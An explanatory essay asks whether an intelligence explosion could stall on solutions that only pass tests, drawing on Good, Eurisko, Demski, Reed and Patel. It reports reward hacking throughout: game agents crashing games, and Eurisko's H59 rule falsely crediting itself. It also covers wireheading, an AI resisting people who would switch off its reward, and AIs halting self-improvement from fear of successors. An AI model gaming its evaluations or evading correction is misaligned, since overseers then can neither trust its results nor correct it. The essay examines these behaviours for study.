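# Could an intelligence explosion stall on solutions that only pass the tests?

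## What it would mean for an intelligence explosion to stall

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that sustains itself because AI systems do AI research, producing better systems that do better research. Whether it would reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the ablest humans, depends partly on how changes to the systems are selected. A system may do well on a test because it has the ability the test is meant to measure, or because it has learned something simpler that earns the same score. If the simpler solutions are selected repeatedly, real progress could stop while the test results look excellent.

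Several fields study parts of this possibility under different names. Forecasters argue about the speed of takeoff, which is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. They project it with equations or simulations called takeoff models. Computer scientists have known for decades how searches get stuck. Engineers who train AI systems record how those systems cheat on their tests, and economists ask whether research gets harder as the easy ideas run out.

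### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) expected that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines. In a passage that the philosopher Chalmers (2010) quotes in *The Singularity*, Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can. Human intelligence would then fall far behind, and the first such machine would be the last invention that people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, includes this condition when quoting Good.

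Good had already considered that the process might fail. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He thought the process would probably not reach a "ceiling", but that if it did, machines would be useful mainly for jobs that need modest intelligence and an immense memory. A note to the essay gives one possible cause: a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organize, much as a business can grow too large.

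Chalmers later argued that the case for an intelligence explosion depends mainly on what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail through diminishing returns. In his example, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, intelligence would rise only about 21% above its starting point. The thesis could also fail because more intelligent systems need not be better designers.

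Shortcuts threaten the argument at this same link. A system that has only learned to score higher on the tests is no better at designing its successor, so the next round starts where the last one did.

### One round of self-improvement

Recent writers call the repeated process recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes it as a chain in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third. He uses the term for both an AI that edits its own files and an AI that builds an entirely new system, whether humans do nearly all of the work or none of it, and even if the gains soon fizzle out.

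In each round, researchers or AI systems propose a change, such as a new training method or chip design, test it, and keep it only if the result beats the current design. They then build a successor from the changes they kept, and the successor helps propose the next ones. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time", and it varies enormously. An AI can take just seconds to redesign the software around a model. Better pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades.

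*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* simplifies the process further. An algorithm searches part of the space of possible algorithms. If it finds a better one, it becomes that one; if not, it does nothing. It then acquires more computing power and searches again. This rule assumes that the algorithm can recognize a better one when it finds it. That assumption is a problem for real systems, because developers can't observe ability directly and have to rely on tests: benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with marks), reward functions (formulas that score a system's behavior during training), other AI systems acting as judges, and human reviewers.

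### The landscape of designs

People often picture this kind of search as a walk across a landscape. Each point is a possible design, and its height is that design's test score. Designs that differ by a small change lie close together, so improving a system in small steps means walking uphill.

*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) calls the method hill-climbing. It can be used on a sealed machine with many input dials and one output number, even if nobody knows the formula connecting them. The climber tries small adjustments around the current setting, moves in the direction that raises the output most steeply, and repeats until the output stops improving. The method is attractive because the effort of finding the uphill direction grows only about in proportion to the number of dials.

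Hill climbing can stop at a local optimum, a design that scores better than every design within reach of a small change, though better ones exist further away. MIT's *Hill Climbing Issues* (2004), a teaching page, draws this as a small peak beside a much higher one and calls it the foothill problem. Every step off the small peak leads down, so an algorithm that accepts only improvements stays there. Minsky's remedy was to force larger steps. In the toy takeoff model, the algorithm gets past a local peak because each improvement widens the area it can search.

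Minsky thought that flat regions, which he called mesas, were usually a bigger problem than false peaks. On hard tasks, he wrote, a small change tends to make either no difference to performance or a very large one, so most of the landscape is flat. A search on a mesa wanders because its steps give no information about which way to go.

### When the test rewards the wrong thing

For the peaks discussed so far, a higher score means a better design. An invented example shows what changes when it doesn't. Suppose developers judge a coding system on 100 programming tasks that never change, each with one expected answer. The system can raise its score by learning to write correct programs, or by storing the expected answers and printing them.

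| Design | Score on the 100 fixed tasks | Correct on 100 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, real programs only | 60 | 60 |
| Slightly better programmer, no stored answers | 62 | 62 |
| Starting system with 10 stored answers | 64 | 60 |
| Starting system with 100 stored answers | 100 | 60 |
| Slightly better programmer with 90 stored answers | 96 | 62 |
| Expert programmer, no stored answers | 97 | 97 |

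A small improvement in the starting system's programming raises its score by two points. Storing the answers to ten tasks raises it by four, because real programs would have solved only six of those ten. The developers keep the higher-scoring version, and after ten such rounds the system has full marks but is no better at programming than it was at the start.

The test scores give the developers no reason to go back. A version that programs slightly better but gives up ten of its stored answers drops to 96, so they discard it. A version that programs better and keeps all its stored answers still scores 100, so the test doesn't favor it, which makes the top of the hill one of Minsky's mesas.

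The stored answers are a degenerate solution, a simple way to score well on a test without the ability the test was meant to measure. Once small changes can no longer raise its score, such a solution is a degenerate local optimum, and selection keeps it. Engineers use a related term, reward hacking, when a trained system or agent raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, describes systems that lost credit for being killed in video games and learned to crash the game when defeat was near.

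The last row of the table matters most because it shows that a large jump would not help here. Even if the search landed on the expert programmer, that design would score three points below the cheat. On an ordinary foothill a large enough jump works, because the distant mountain scores higher. Changing the test would help, however. If the developers wrote 100 new tasks for every round, stored answers would earn no points, the right-hand column would become the score, and small steps towards real skill would gain points again. A degenerate local optimum therefore depends on the test as much as on the search, and a process that can revise its own tests has a way out that a process with fixed tests lacks.

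### Traps, plateaus and ceilings

A stall is any lasting halt or near-halt in real improvement, and it comes in three kinds. In a trap, better designs exist, but the process does not reach them because it is stuck at a local optimum, degenerate or not. A plateau is a stretch of little or no progress that later ends, for instance because someone finds a new method or writes a better test. A ceiling is a level the process cannot pass because of limits set by its method, data, hardware or the laws of physics.

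The ceiling on an intelligence explosion can be at very different levels. Ord lists limits on intelligence itself, limits on how much intelligence a given amount of energy and matter can support, and lower limits specific to silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. He adds that the explosion may stop even earlier because of limitations in the AI that began it. That last case is close to a trap, because if a different starting system would have progressed further, better designs were possible.

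The three kinds of stall are distinct in theory but hard to tell apart while one is happening, because the curve is flat in all three cases. They still need different responses. More search may free a process from an ordinary trap but does nothing against a ceiling, and a plateau may require only waiting.

During some stalls, test scores keep rising. In the coding example, the score climbed from 60 to 100 while ability stayed at 60, so anyone watching the benchmark would have reported rapid progress. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects that an AI improving itself in isolation would appear to approach superintelligence while really getting better at its tests. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) He cites SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems from real software projects, where he says the projects'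 maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept. This establishes a gap between score and usefulness but not a stall, because both could be rising, with usefulness some way behind.

A stall can also be partial. Chalmers points out that the ability that drives its own improvement may not be the one people care about. Programming skill might explode while skill at scientific or social problems barely improves. The gains in programming would be real but would fall well short of the explosion Good described.

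Shortcuts are only one possible cause of a stall. An explosion might also stop because computing power or data runs short, because new ideas get harder to find, or because a government, a company or the AI systems themselves decide to stop it. Salib predicts that the AI systems would do so, because they would have reason to fear more capable successors.

### Where opinion divides

One view is that shortcuts will trap self-improving AI, because designs that merely satisfy the tests will win and then direct the next round of improvement. A second is that improvement will continue only on checkable tasks, those whose results people or machines can judge quickly, easily and reliably, such as formal proofs. A third is that self-improving AI will run into shortcuts and local optima along the way but get past them.

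These views disagree about facts, some of which researchers can already study. One is how often a search stays stuck when designs can vary in a vast number of ways and the searcher can make long jumps as well as small steps. Chalmers thinks both features make a permanent trap less likely, but the coding example shows that they are not enough if the test ranks the better design lower. Much therefore depends on whether people and AI systems can repair tests as fast as new systems learn to beat them. The view that ties progress to checking depends on how far skill gained on checkable tasks carries over to work that nobody can grade reliably. The views also disagree about how much shortcuts would slow progress. If shortcuts waste a large share of every round, the rest may still be enough to keep the process accelerating, or each generation may add less than the one before.

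## The view that shortcuts will trap self-improving AI

Writers who expect shortcuts to trap self-improving AI have mostly argued for one part of the idea at a time. Put together, their strongest case runs like this:

1. A self-improving process needs tests to select its improvements.
2. Every practical test has degenerate solutions.
3. Degenerate solutions are simpler than real ones, so a search tends to find them first.
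4. Once the process keeps a degenerate solution, that solution shapes the proposals and tests of the next round.
5. Real improvement can therefore stop while scores keep rising.

The first premise is hard to reject. The alternative to testing a change is to prove in advance that it will help. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reviews designs that would search every possible program up to some length and adopt one only with a proof that it is better. In theory such a search would find a better program if one existed, but it would need far more computation than anyone could supply, so in practice everyone has to try changes and measure the results.

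The second premise is true of any fixed list of questions, as the coding example showed, but it is weaker for formal proofs. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so cheating would require a bug in the checker or a badly stated theorem. General intelligence is much harder to test. Yampolskiy points out that a change usually brings gains in some areas and losses in others, and asks how anyone would rank a program that is better at chess against one that is better at poker. He adds that a self-improving system would have to test intelligence above its own level, a problem he calls unsolved.

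Whether the third premise holds depends on the size of the test. Storing 100 answers is easier than learning to program, but if the test has a billion varied questions, learning to program becomes the simpler way to pass.

The fourth and fifth premises are conjecture. Yampolskiy supports the fourth by comparing software bugs to mutations in living things. Bugs that don't hurt performance are very hard to detect, he argues, so they can build up over the generations until the software breaks down or misjudges the quality of its successors. He offers this as a concern and reports no experiment. The fifth premise requires even more. Nobody could repair the tests, and shortcuts would have to take over nearly every round, since a process that wasted nine rounds in ten would still improve.

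### Eurisko

Researchers have some direct experience of a program that rewrote its own rules. In the 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking for examples of any new concept. By combining and altering its concepts, AM arrived at the natural numbers, arithmetic and the primes. After about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good began to fall, from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it turned to concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

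Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, attributed both AM's success and its failure to the length of its definitions. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics, and made new concepts by changing the code. If useful ideas have short descriptions, a program will often find them even when it knows little about the subject. But as AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and most changes then produced nothing useful.

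AM also had no way to improve its heuristics, which suited sets better than numbers. Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 to remove this limit. It stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so heuristics could create new heuristics and examine or change existing ones, including those that made the changes. The first results were terrible because each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, and almost any change made it useless. Over about six years Lenat split the blocks into many small labeled parts, cutting the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the program began to produce heuristics that worked.

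In one episode, a heuristic called H12 had been useful many times, and another heuristic recommended generalizing anything with such a record. Eurisko therefore made a copy of H12 that replaced an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The copy's conditions were met far more often than H12's, but it was relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these would be too extreme, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how it did. The rule against replacing "and" with "or" became permanent, as did a variant of another. Eurisko had identified a bad change from its results and learned from it, which will become impossible if the trap argument is right.

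Eurisko also succeeded outside Lenat's laboratory, in Traveller, a war game in which each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Eurisko simulated some 10,000 battles, and every morning Lenat read the results, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes. Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought about twenty lightly armored ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored. In the first match, Eurisko lost fifty ships and its opponent lost nineteen of twenty. Eurisko won the tournament. The organizers then changed the rules, removing most of its advantages, but it designed a new fleet and won again in 1982. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and the program 40%.

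The second victory suggests that Eurisko had learned more than one trick. Traveller was an unusually good subject for such a program because the rulebook fully describes how a battle works, so a simulation can be almost perfect. Lenat warned that a discovery program cannot get beyond the knowledge in its simulator. For example, a program with a simulation of Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but would never find Einstein's.

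### The rule that took the credit

Eurisko gave each of its heuristics a rating called Worth, on a scale up to 1,000, and all else being equal, it ran the higher-rated ones. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, quickly reached 999. Lenat was excited but could not see what made H59 so good. He watched it closely and found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

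Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent. Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard he wrote. He eventually added a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify. He had also hoped that Eurisko would improve its control code, the part that decides what to do next, but every attempt produced bugs. Eurisko also once created a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. That heuristic was machine-made too, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko chose to delete.

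H59 fits the first three premises very well. Eurisko needed a rating to choose among its rules, the rating had a loophole, and the program found the loophole early. H59 also partly supports the fourth premise, because its undeserved rating gave it priority over useful rules. But the shortcut did not last, because a person outside the system asked what the rule was for, which no rating inside the system could have shown.

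### Why the program ran down

Lenat mentions in his paper that Eurisko ran out of things to try in Traveller. Its list of tasks for the game shrank until, days later, the program merged it into the list for games in general. Lenat is optimistic in the paper about the project as a whole, but later writers say that all of Eurisko stalled, and they disagree about why. Two of them, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, argued in 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*).

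Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. In his view it stopped because each improvement led to too few further ones. He compared it with an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If running such a compiler on its own code makes it 20% faster, it can then find a few more savings in the same time, which brings the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%, but never past 25%. He argued that Eurisko lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. This fits one of Lenat's own experiments, in which simulated animals hardly evolved when their mutations were random but evolved quickly when heuristics guided the mutations. Yudkowsky therefore thought Eurisko's failure offered little reassurance about a system that starts with human-level intelligence and can also modify itself.

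Hanson gave more weight to Lenat's own conclusion that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat spent much of his later career on Cyc, a huge collection of common-sense knowledge that people entered by hand. Hanson found this reasonable, and noted that if knowledge matters more than design, an explosion driven by better designs is less likely. He made a similar point about Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. The team was far ahead of its time, but its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. According to Hanson, most tools become effective only through thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

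Neither man blamed cheating, and Eurisko stalled even after Lenat had dealt with it. Eurisko is therefore good evidence that a self-modifying program can find shortcuts early, but poor evidence that shortcuts make such a program stall.

### Research that only looks right

A newer form of the worry concerns AI systems that do research for people. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (2025) builds on an argument by John Wentworth, a fellow AI safety researcher. Both use "slop", a dismissive term for low-quality AI output that can look fine at first glance.

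In Wentworth's scenario, a company builds an AI that can greatly speed up research. Its safety team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence, meaning how to make sure it acts as people intend. The AI produces an answer that looks right but isn't. The team cannot check the answer by building a superintelligence and watching it, because a mistake could kill everyone. So the company adopts the answer, lets the AI improve itself further, and discovers the error too late or not at all. The AI need not be trying to deceive anyone. Wentworth's explanation, which is close to the third premise, is that an argument that sounds good to a particular group of researchers is much easier to find than a solution to their problem.

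Demski's evidence came from his own work in mathematics. When he asked AI models for new proofs, they tended to produce plausible text that assumed, partway through, what it was meant to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose faulty proofs fooled him for a while, and he needed longer to find the errors in proofs from o1, a later model. He concluded that when a convincing answer and a correct one conflicted, the models were much more likely to give the convincing one. Those models date from 2024, and AI systems have since solved famous open problems with proofs that computers have checked. Demski's examples are therefore weak evidence about what AI can do in mathematics now, but they still matter for subjects that have no proof checker.

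In Wentworth's scenario, however, the AI keeps getting more capable and only the safety research fails, so it is not a stall. The scenario would support the trap view only if bad ideas also held back the research that makes AI more capable.

A commenter on Demski's post argued that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good and fail, its ideas for improving itself should too, so it could not bring about the disaster that Wentworth describes. The commenter also thought that the main obstacle to superintelligence is learning to form correct and coherent understandings of unfamiliar subjects, which is more or less the ability to avoid slop. If so, an AI that kept producing slop would remain fairly weak, and a company would not mistake it for a superintelligence for long. An AI could reach superintelligence only by overcoming the problem.

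Demski replied that the two kinds of idea get different feedback. Developers can quickly test what a proposed improvement does in the short term, so they will discard ideas that plainly don't work, however many an AI produces. The trouble comes from ideas that appear to work but cause problems later. He preferred to distinguish effects that show soon from effects that show late, rather than capability research from safety research. An AI trained on quick feedback should also become better at predicting quick effects, but may remain bad at predicting slow ones.

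Demski gave the example of a developer who tried an AI tool meant to build whole applications from a written request. The developer tested it on a few simple cases and said it was like magic. A few hours later, he decided it had seemed that way mainly because someone had optimized it for the simple cases a new user would try first. Demski expected later tools to impress people for days or weeks before disappointing them, and eventually for months or years. He was extrapolating from one developer's experience, but the trap argument works only if this prediction is right.

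This reply answers only part of the objection. It explains how an AI could be good enough to improve itself and still build in mistakes, but it does not show that those mistakes would outweigh the improvements.

### The delay before a flaw shows

If Demski is right, how often an AI has bad ideas matters less than how long the bad ones take to fail. Eurisko produced a small example when it worked on its own Lisp code. Lisp has a slow test called EQUAL, which checks whether two things have the same contents, and a fast one called EQ, which checks whether they are the same object. Eurisko detected that EQ often gave the same answer as EQUAL and began to substitute it. This saved time immediately, but the error appeared only when the program compared two separate lists with the same contents, which EQ failed to match. Lenat reports that most substitutions of this kind were bugs, though a few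 were real improvements.

The delay matters because the process keeps going in the meantime. If a flaw takes time *d* to show and each round takes time *g*, about *d*/*g* rounds will build on the flaw before anyone knows about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each round has a 10% chance of letting in a hidden flaw and that every flaw takes 26 weeks to show. The chance that the current system has no hidden flaw is then 0.9 to the power *d*/*g*.

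| Length of a round | Rounds completed before a flaw shows | Chance that the current system has no hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 2 | 81% |
| About a month | 6 | 53% |
| 1 week | 26 | 6% |

The AIs in the first and last rows are equally prone to bad ideas, but the one in the last row moves on sooner. An intelligence explosion is supposed to speed up, so it would move down the table unless testing sped up too. Some testing would, because faster AI systems can run more experiments and read more code. But some flaws would still take months to find, such as those that appear only when people use a system for a long project. A formal proof can be checked almost immediately, and Demski himself says he would ask for a machine-checkable version and treat failure to supply one as failure.

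Even a long delay does not make a trap by itself, because developers can return to the last sound version and try something else once the flaw shows. They may lose half a year of work, but that is a plateau. A lasting trap requires a flaw that never shows, or one that damages the tests that would have revealed it, as in Yampolskiy's account of errors that spoil a system's judgment of its successors. Demski suggests this could happen if an AI does very well on every task that people can easily test but fails abruptly on tasks slightly beyond those. People would then overestimate the AI, and it would overestimate itself too if it could not detect its own blind spots.

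### Systems with no reason to leave

A capable AI might understand that its solution only passes the tests and still keep it, because greater intelligence would help it find better designs without giving it a reason to prefer them. The coding system with 100 stored answers, for instance, could recognize that an expert programmer would be far more useful to its developers. But if its goal is the test score, it would have no reason to become one, since that would lower its score.

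People sometimes reason in the same way. Many would refuse a drug that made them blissful and indifferent to everything else, because they judge the offer by what they care about now. An AI that learns from rewards could do the same. If a robot's trainers press a button each time it writes a prime number on a blackboard, it may come to value primes on the blackboard. It would then judge every plan by how many primes result, including plans to change its own goals. It could become much more intelligent and never reconsider that goal.

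One objection is that more ability helps with almost any goal, so Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as something an intelligent system would want as a means to its other aims. The prime-writing robot, for example, could write more primes with a faster arm. How much a system gains from more ability depends on whether its goal has an upper limit. A system with full marks on a fixed test has nothing further to gain except security, while one that wants as many primes as possible can always use more ability.

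Yampolskiy expects a different failure, called "wireheading", in which a system gives itself the reward directly without doing what was supposed to earn it. After reviewing the arguments, he concludes that self-improving optimizers above a certain level of ability will choose to do this. He also cites Orseau and Ring's "Simpleton Gambit", a thought experiment in which an agent accepts a change that harms it because the reward offered is high enough. The robot would discover the button and press it all day. It might then find that it could alter its memory of the button presses, and keep making such changes until it no longer pursued anything.

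The two predictions conflict. A robot that cares about primes has no reason to press its own button, because that would produce no primes, and a robot that cares about the button has no reason to keep writing primes. Which robot training would produce depends on whether the system comes to value the reward or the things that brought the reward. Yampolskiy's conclusion assumes that it comes to value the reward. H59 is the closest thing to a real example, but it was one rule, with no goals of its own, in a large program that otherwise kept working. Lenat's remedy was to put the evaluation code out of the program's reach. Yampolskiy leaves open whether every self-improving system would need parts that stay fixed from one generation to the next, such as its goals and the module that checks its changes.

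Tampering with its reward would not necessarily stop an AI from becoming more capable. If people might switch off the reward, an AI that cared only about that reward would have good reason to get better at stopping them.

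## The view that improvement will continue only where success can be checked

Some tests are much harder to cheat than others. A formal proof leaves almost no room for shortcuts, while a business plan can look excellent and still lose money. Some writers therefore expect self-improving AI to keep getting better at mathematics, programming and much of AI research, but to level off at work whose results nobody can judge quickly and reliably. A company might automate all of its AI research and end up with a system that is superhuman at mathematics but unable to run a restaurant.

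### Mathematics and the proof checker

Mathematics is the best example. By mid-2026, an AI had disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which held that however points are arranged on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said he was impressed that the disproof connected two areas of mathematics nobody had known were related. In January, a forecaster at Planned Obsolescence (2026) had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, there was news of AI proving dozens of obscure theorems, and that prediction was in doubt. AI systems have since settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and computer science, in several cases with proofs in a language called Lean.

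Lean comes with a proof checker, so an AI can quickly find out whether a proof it has written is valid. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, compares this to training a chess program that has the rules of the game built in. An AI can generate huge numbers of attempted proofs, discard those that Lean rejects and train on the rest, and in theory it will keep improving. Lean would reject a convincing proof with a gap in it, like the ones that fooled Demski, so the AI would not train on it.

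The main remaining loophole is that the theorem may be stated wrongly. Suppose someone mistakenly writes a theorem about numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such numbers exist, so Lean will accept a trivial proof of any claim about them. People still have to read the statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

Lean also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving, so even in mathematics it covers only part of the work. Ord told Wiblin that there are infinitely many true mathematical statements, most of them uninteresting, and that it wasn't clear AI could pick out the interesting ones. He also doubted that AI could create a new theory the way Claude Shannon created information theory, which gave people questions they had not known how to ask.

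Strategy and management have no equivalent of Lean. A chief executive may wait years to learn whether a plan was good, and can't try a different one under the same conditions. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Where no such reward exists, he writes, "performance may plateau". He makes this point briefly in a paper about the mathematics of growth and does not test it.

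The proofs are also weaker evidence for this view than they look, because mathematics has an enormous written record as well as results that are easy to check. Reed's essay, *The Goodhart Singularity*, puts more weight on the written record.

### Reed's argument from practice

In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance at over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved. Reed does not dispute that AI research could be automated, but he disputes that the automated researchers, working inside a data center, would soon produce an AI that is superhuman at everything. He doesn't think such a system would work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company.

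Reed first argues that AI systems become good at whatever they practice. If they were acquiring one general intelligence, he says, their abilities should be more even. AI can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but is nowhere near able to practice law. Companies now fill many of the gaps with reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model learns by trial and error. Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, says a single engineer spends about a week on each one to fix one failure noticed in a leading model. Reed doubts that anyone will reach superintelligence by fixing failures one at a time.

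Uneven ability shows that practice matters, but not that practice at one task does nothing for another. Reed admits that he may be underestimating how widely this kind of training carries over, though he thinks the companies would have demonstrated wide carry-over by now if it existed. A commenter on the essay pointed out that small models sometimes train for a long time with little sign of general understanding and then acquire it suddenly, an effect called grokking. If larger systems do the same across many subjects, their present unevenness is a poor guide to what they will be able to do after more training. The commenter conceded that nobody knows where the threshold is.

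Reed next claims that the material for most kinds of practice does not exist. The internet is full of text about work, but little of it records the work itself. He compares training on it to teaching a chess program from commentary on games instead of from the games. An AI can write persuasive advice about the card game Dominion and still play it badly, because training rewarded it for advice that looked good. Programming is the major exception, since the text of a program is the finished work. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours producing examples of programming for AI to learn from. He thinks most other jobs are in that position now.

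This part of the argument is persuasive about jobs that depend on unrecorded experience, but less so about office work, much of which already passes through documents, messages and spreadsheets. A company that wanted those records would have to buy them or persuade customers to share them, a commercial problem that may be fairly quick to solve. The same commenter suggested that AI companies could start with industries where deployment is easy, such as online software, and use the data they gather there to make their systems more general.

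### Learning more from less

One reply to Reed is that AI could learn to need less data. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, argues this in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026). A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo needed vastly more driving to train its cars. Human learning therefore shows that far more efficient learning is possible, and Davidson expects automated researchers to quickly discover how to achieve it.

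Reed responds by citing other researchers who attribute most of the gains in what AI learns from a given amount of computing to better data, and less to better algorithms. He also argues that efficiency is useless when there is nothing to learn from. This second argument doesn't rule out Davidson's proposal, which needs only a small amount of real practice. The teenager's 20 hours are real practice, and an AI company can arrange a small amount in most occupations. The disagreement is therefore about how long it takes to collect enough, which depends heavily on how soon each attempt can be judged.

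Suppose an AI has to learn from a series of attempts, each building on the result of the last. If a proof checker takes ten seconds per attempt, a thousand attempts take less than three hours. If the AI is learning to run a restaurant, and each attempt takes six months to judge, ten attempts take five years. The AI could open a hundred restaurants at once and learn more from each round, but it would still wait six months for the results. An AI that learned well enough to need only two rounds would finish in one year instead of five, but even a single round would take far longer than the thousand proof attempts.

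The same difference appears between chess and driving. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, mastered chess in four hours of training. Developers of self-driving cars tried a similar approach, Transformer reports, but needed decades because safety and other practical limits slowed each round of learning. Learning was slow even though anyone can recognize a crash, because mistakes on the road can do harm.

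Reed expects delays to add up in AI research too. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, developers would need months of recordings before they could start. Their first attempt to use the recordings would fail, and they would then have to work out how to learn from this new kind of data. He thinks such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments, described a shortage of experts. Some of his environments train models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and only a limited number of people are skilled enough at such attacks to design the tasks. But AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson thinks the market "will find a way," though neither side can yet say how far money would shorten the delays.

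### Simulated practice

If real practice is slow, an AI might practice in simulations. Eurisko did this successfully in the game Traveller, but few real activities have such complete rules. Reed asks how an AI with only a score on a presidency test could know whether it had made its successor better at becoming president of the United States. Automated researchers who don't understand politics would write a bad test. The Transformer article calls this a catch-22, because models don't understand messy situations well enough to simulate them and can't learn to understand them without data from those situations.

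An AI that understands a subject only slightly can still build a rough simulation, test what it learns on a few real cases and correct the simulation where it was wrong. Engineers use models of bridges and aircraft in roughly this way. This method weakens Reed's claim that simulation won't help, but it supports his claim that the data center can't be sealed off, because it requires real cases.

Reed also makes a more speculative argument, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that some information does not exist until people act. Even customers do not know exactly what they will pay for a new product until it is on sale, so a perfectly intelligent simulator in a data center could not work it out beforehand. This seems right, but human founders and generals also have to act without such information, and some are much better at it than others. A superintelligence could be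 better than all of them and still need to try things.

Developers might still build an AI that lacks these skills at release but would pick them up very quickly afterward. Researchers call this ability to keep learning from experience after training "continual learning". Reed doubts that isolated researchers could develop it well, because they would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. This is the weakest step in his argument. Developers can test a learning method on games, programming languages or branches of mathematics that are new to it, where results are checkable, and measure how fast it improves. But they can't check in this way whether a method that learns new games quickly will also learn to run a hospital.

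Reed leaves open the possibility of superintelligence, and he thinks the world will almost certainly look very different in 50 years. He predicts that most abilities will plateau, and that the plateau will end as companies put AI to work throughout the economy. He describes a way for a company to do this without customers, by building its own factories and recording their workers, but that too would take time and a great deal of money.

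### An explosion outside the laboratory

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, had earlier described what might follow such a plateau. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argues that AI mainly lacks the ability to learn on the job. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can.) He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after her first mistake and gives written notes to the next, who has never played either. No set of notes would be good enough to teach the saxophone this way. He thinks users of current models are stuck with this method, because a model loses whatever it learned in one session before the next begins.

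If developers solved this problem, copies of one AI could work in thousands of different jobs and combine what they learned, which no person can do. Patel thinks such an AI might quite rapidly become a superintelligence even if its algorithms improved no further, a process he calls a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does.

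Patel and Reed agree that superintelligence needs wide deployment, but Reed thinks the data is missing, while Patel thinks the ability to learn from it is missing. This makes Patel's view easier to overturn, since one good discovery inside a laboratory could provide that ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) finds it implausible that automated researchers could solve a problem people have failed to solve for most of a century while lacking the basic learning abilities of a child. But researchers don't need to have an ability in order to build it, just as engineers don't need to be able to fly in order to design aircraft.

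Patel's evidence from the AI companies' behavior is better. They are paying for environments that teach models to use Excel and web browsers. He argues that most of this spending would be pointless if the companies expected that their models would soon learn the way people do. He considers the reply that teaching a common tool once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for tools such as browsers, but not for the many small skills that belong to a single workplace. He describes a dinner where one guest was a biologist whose job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher there said that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel's answer was that nobody would find it worthwhile to build a training process for one laboratory's slides, and then another for the next small task.

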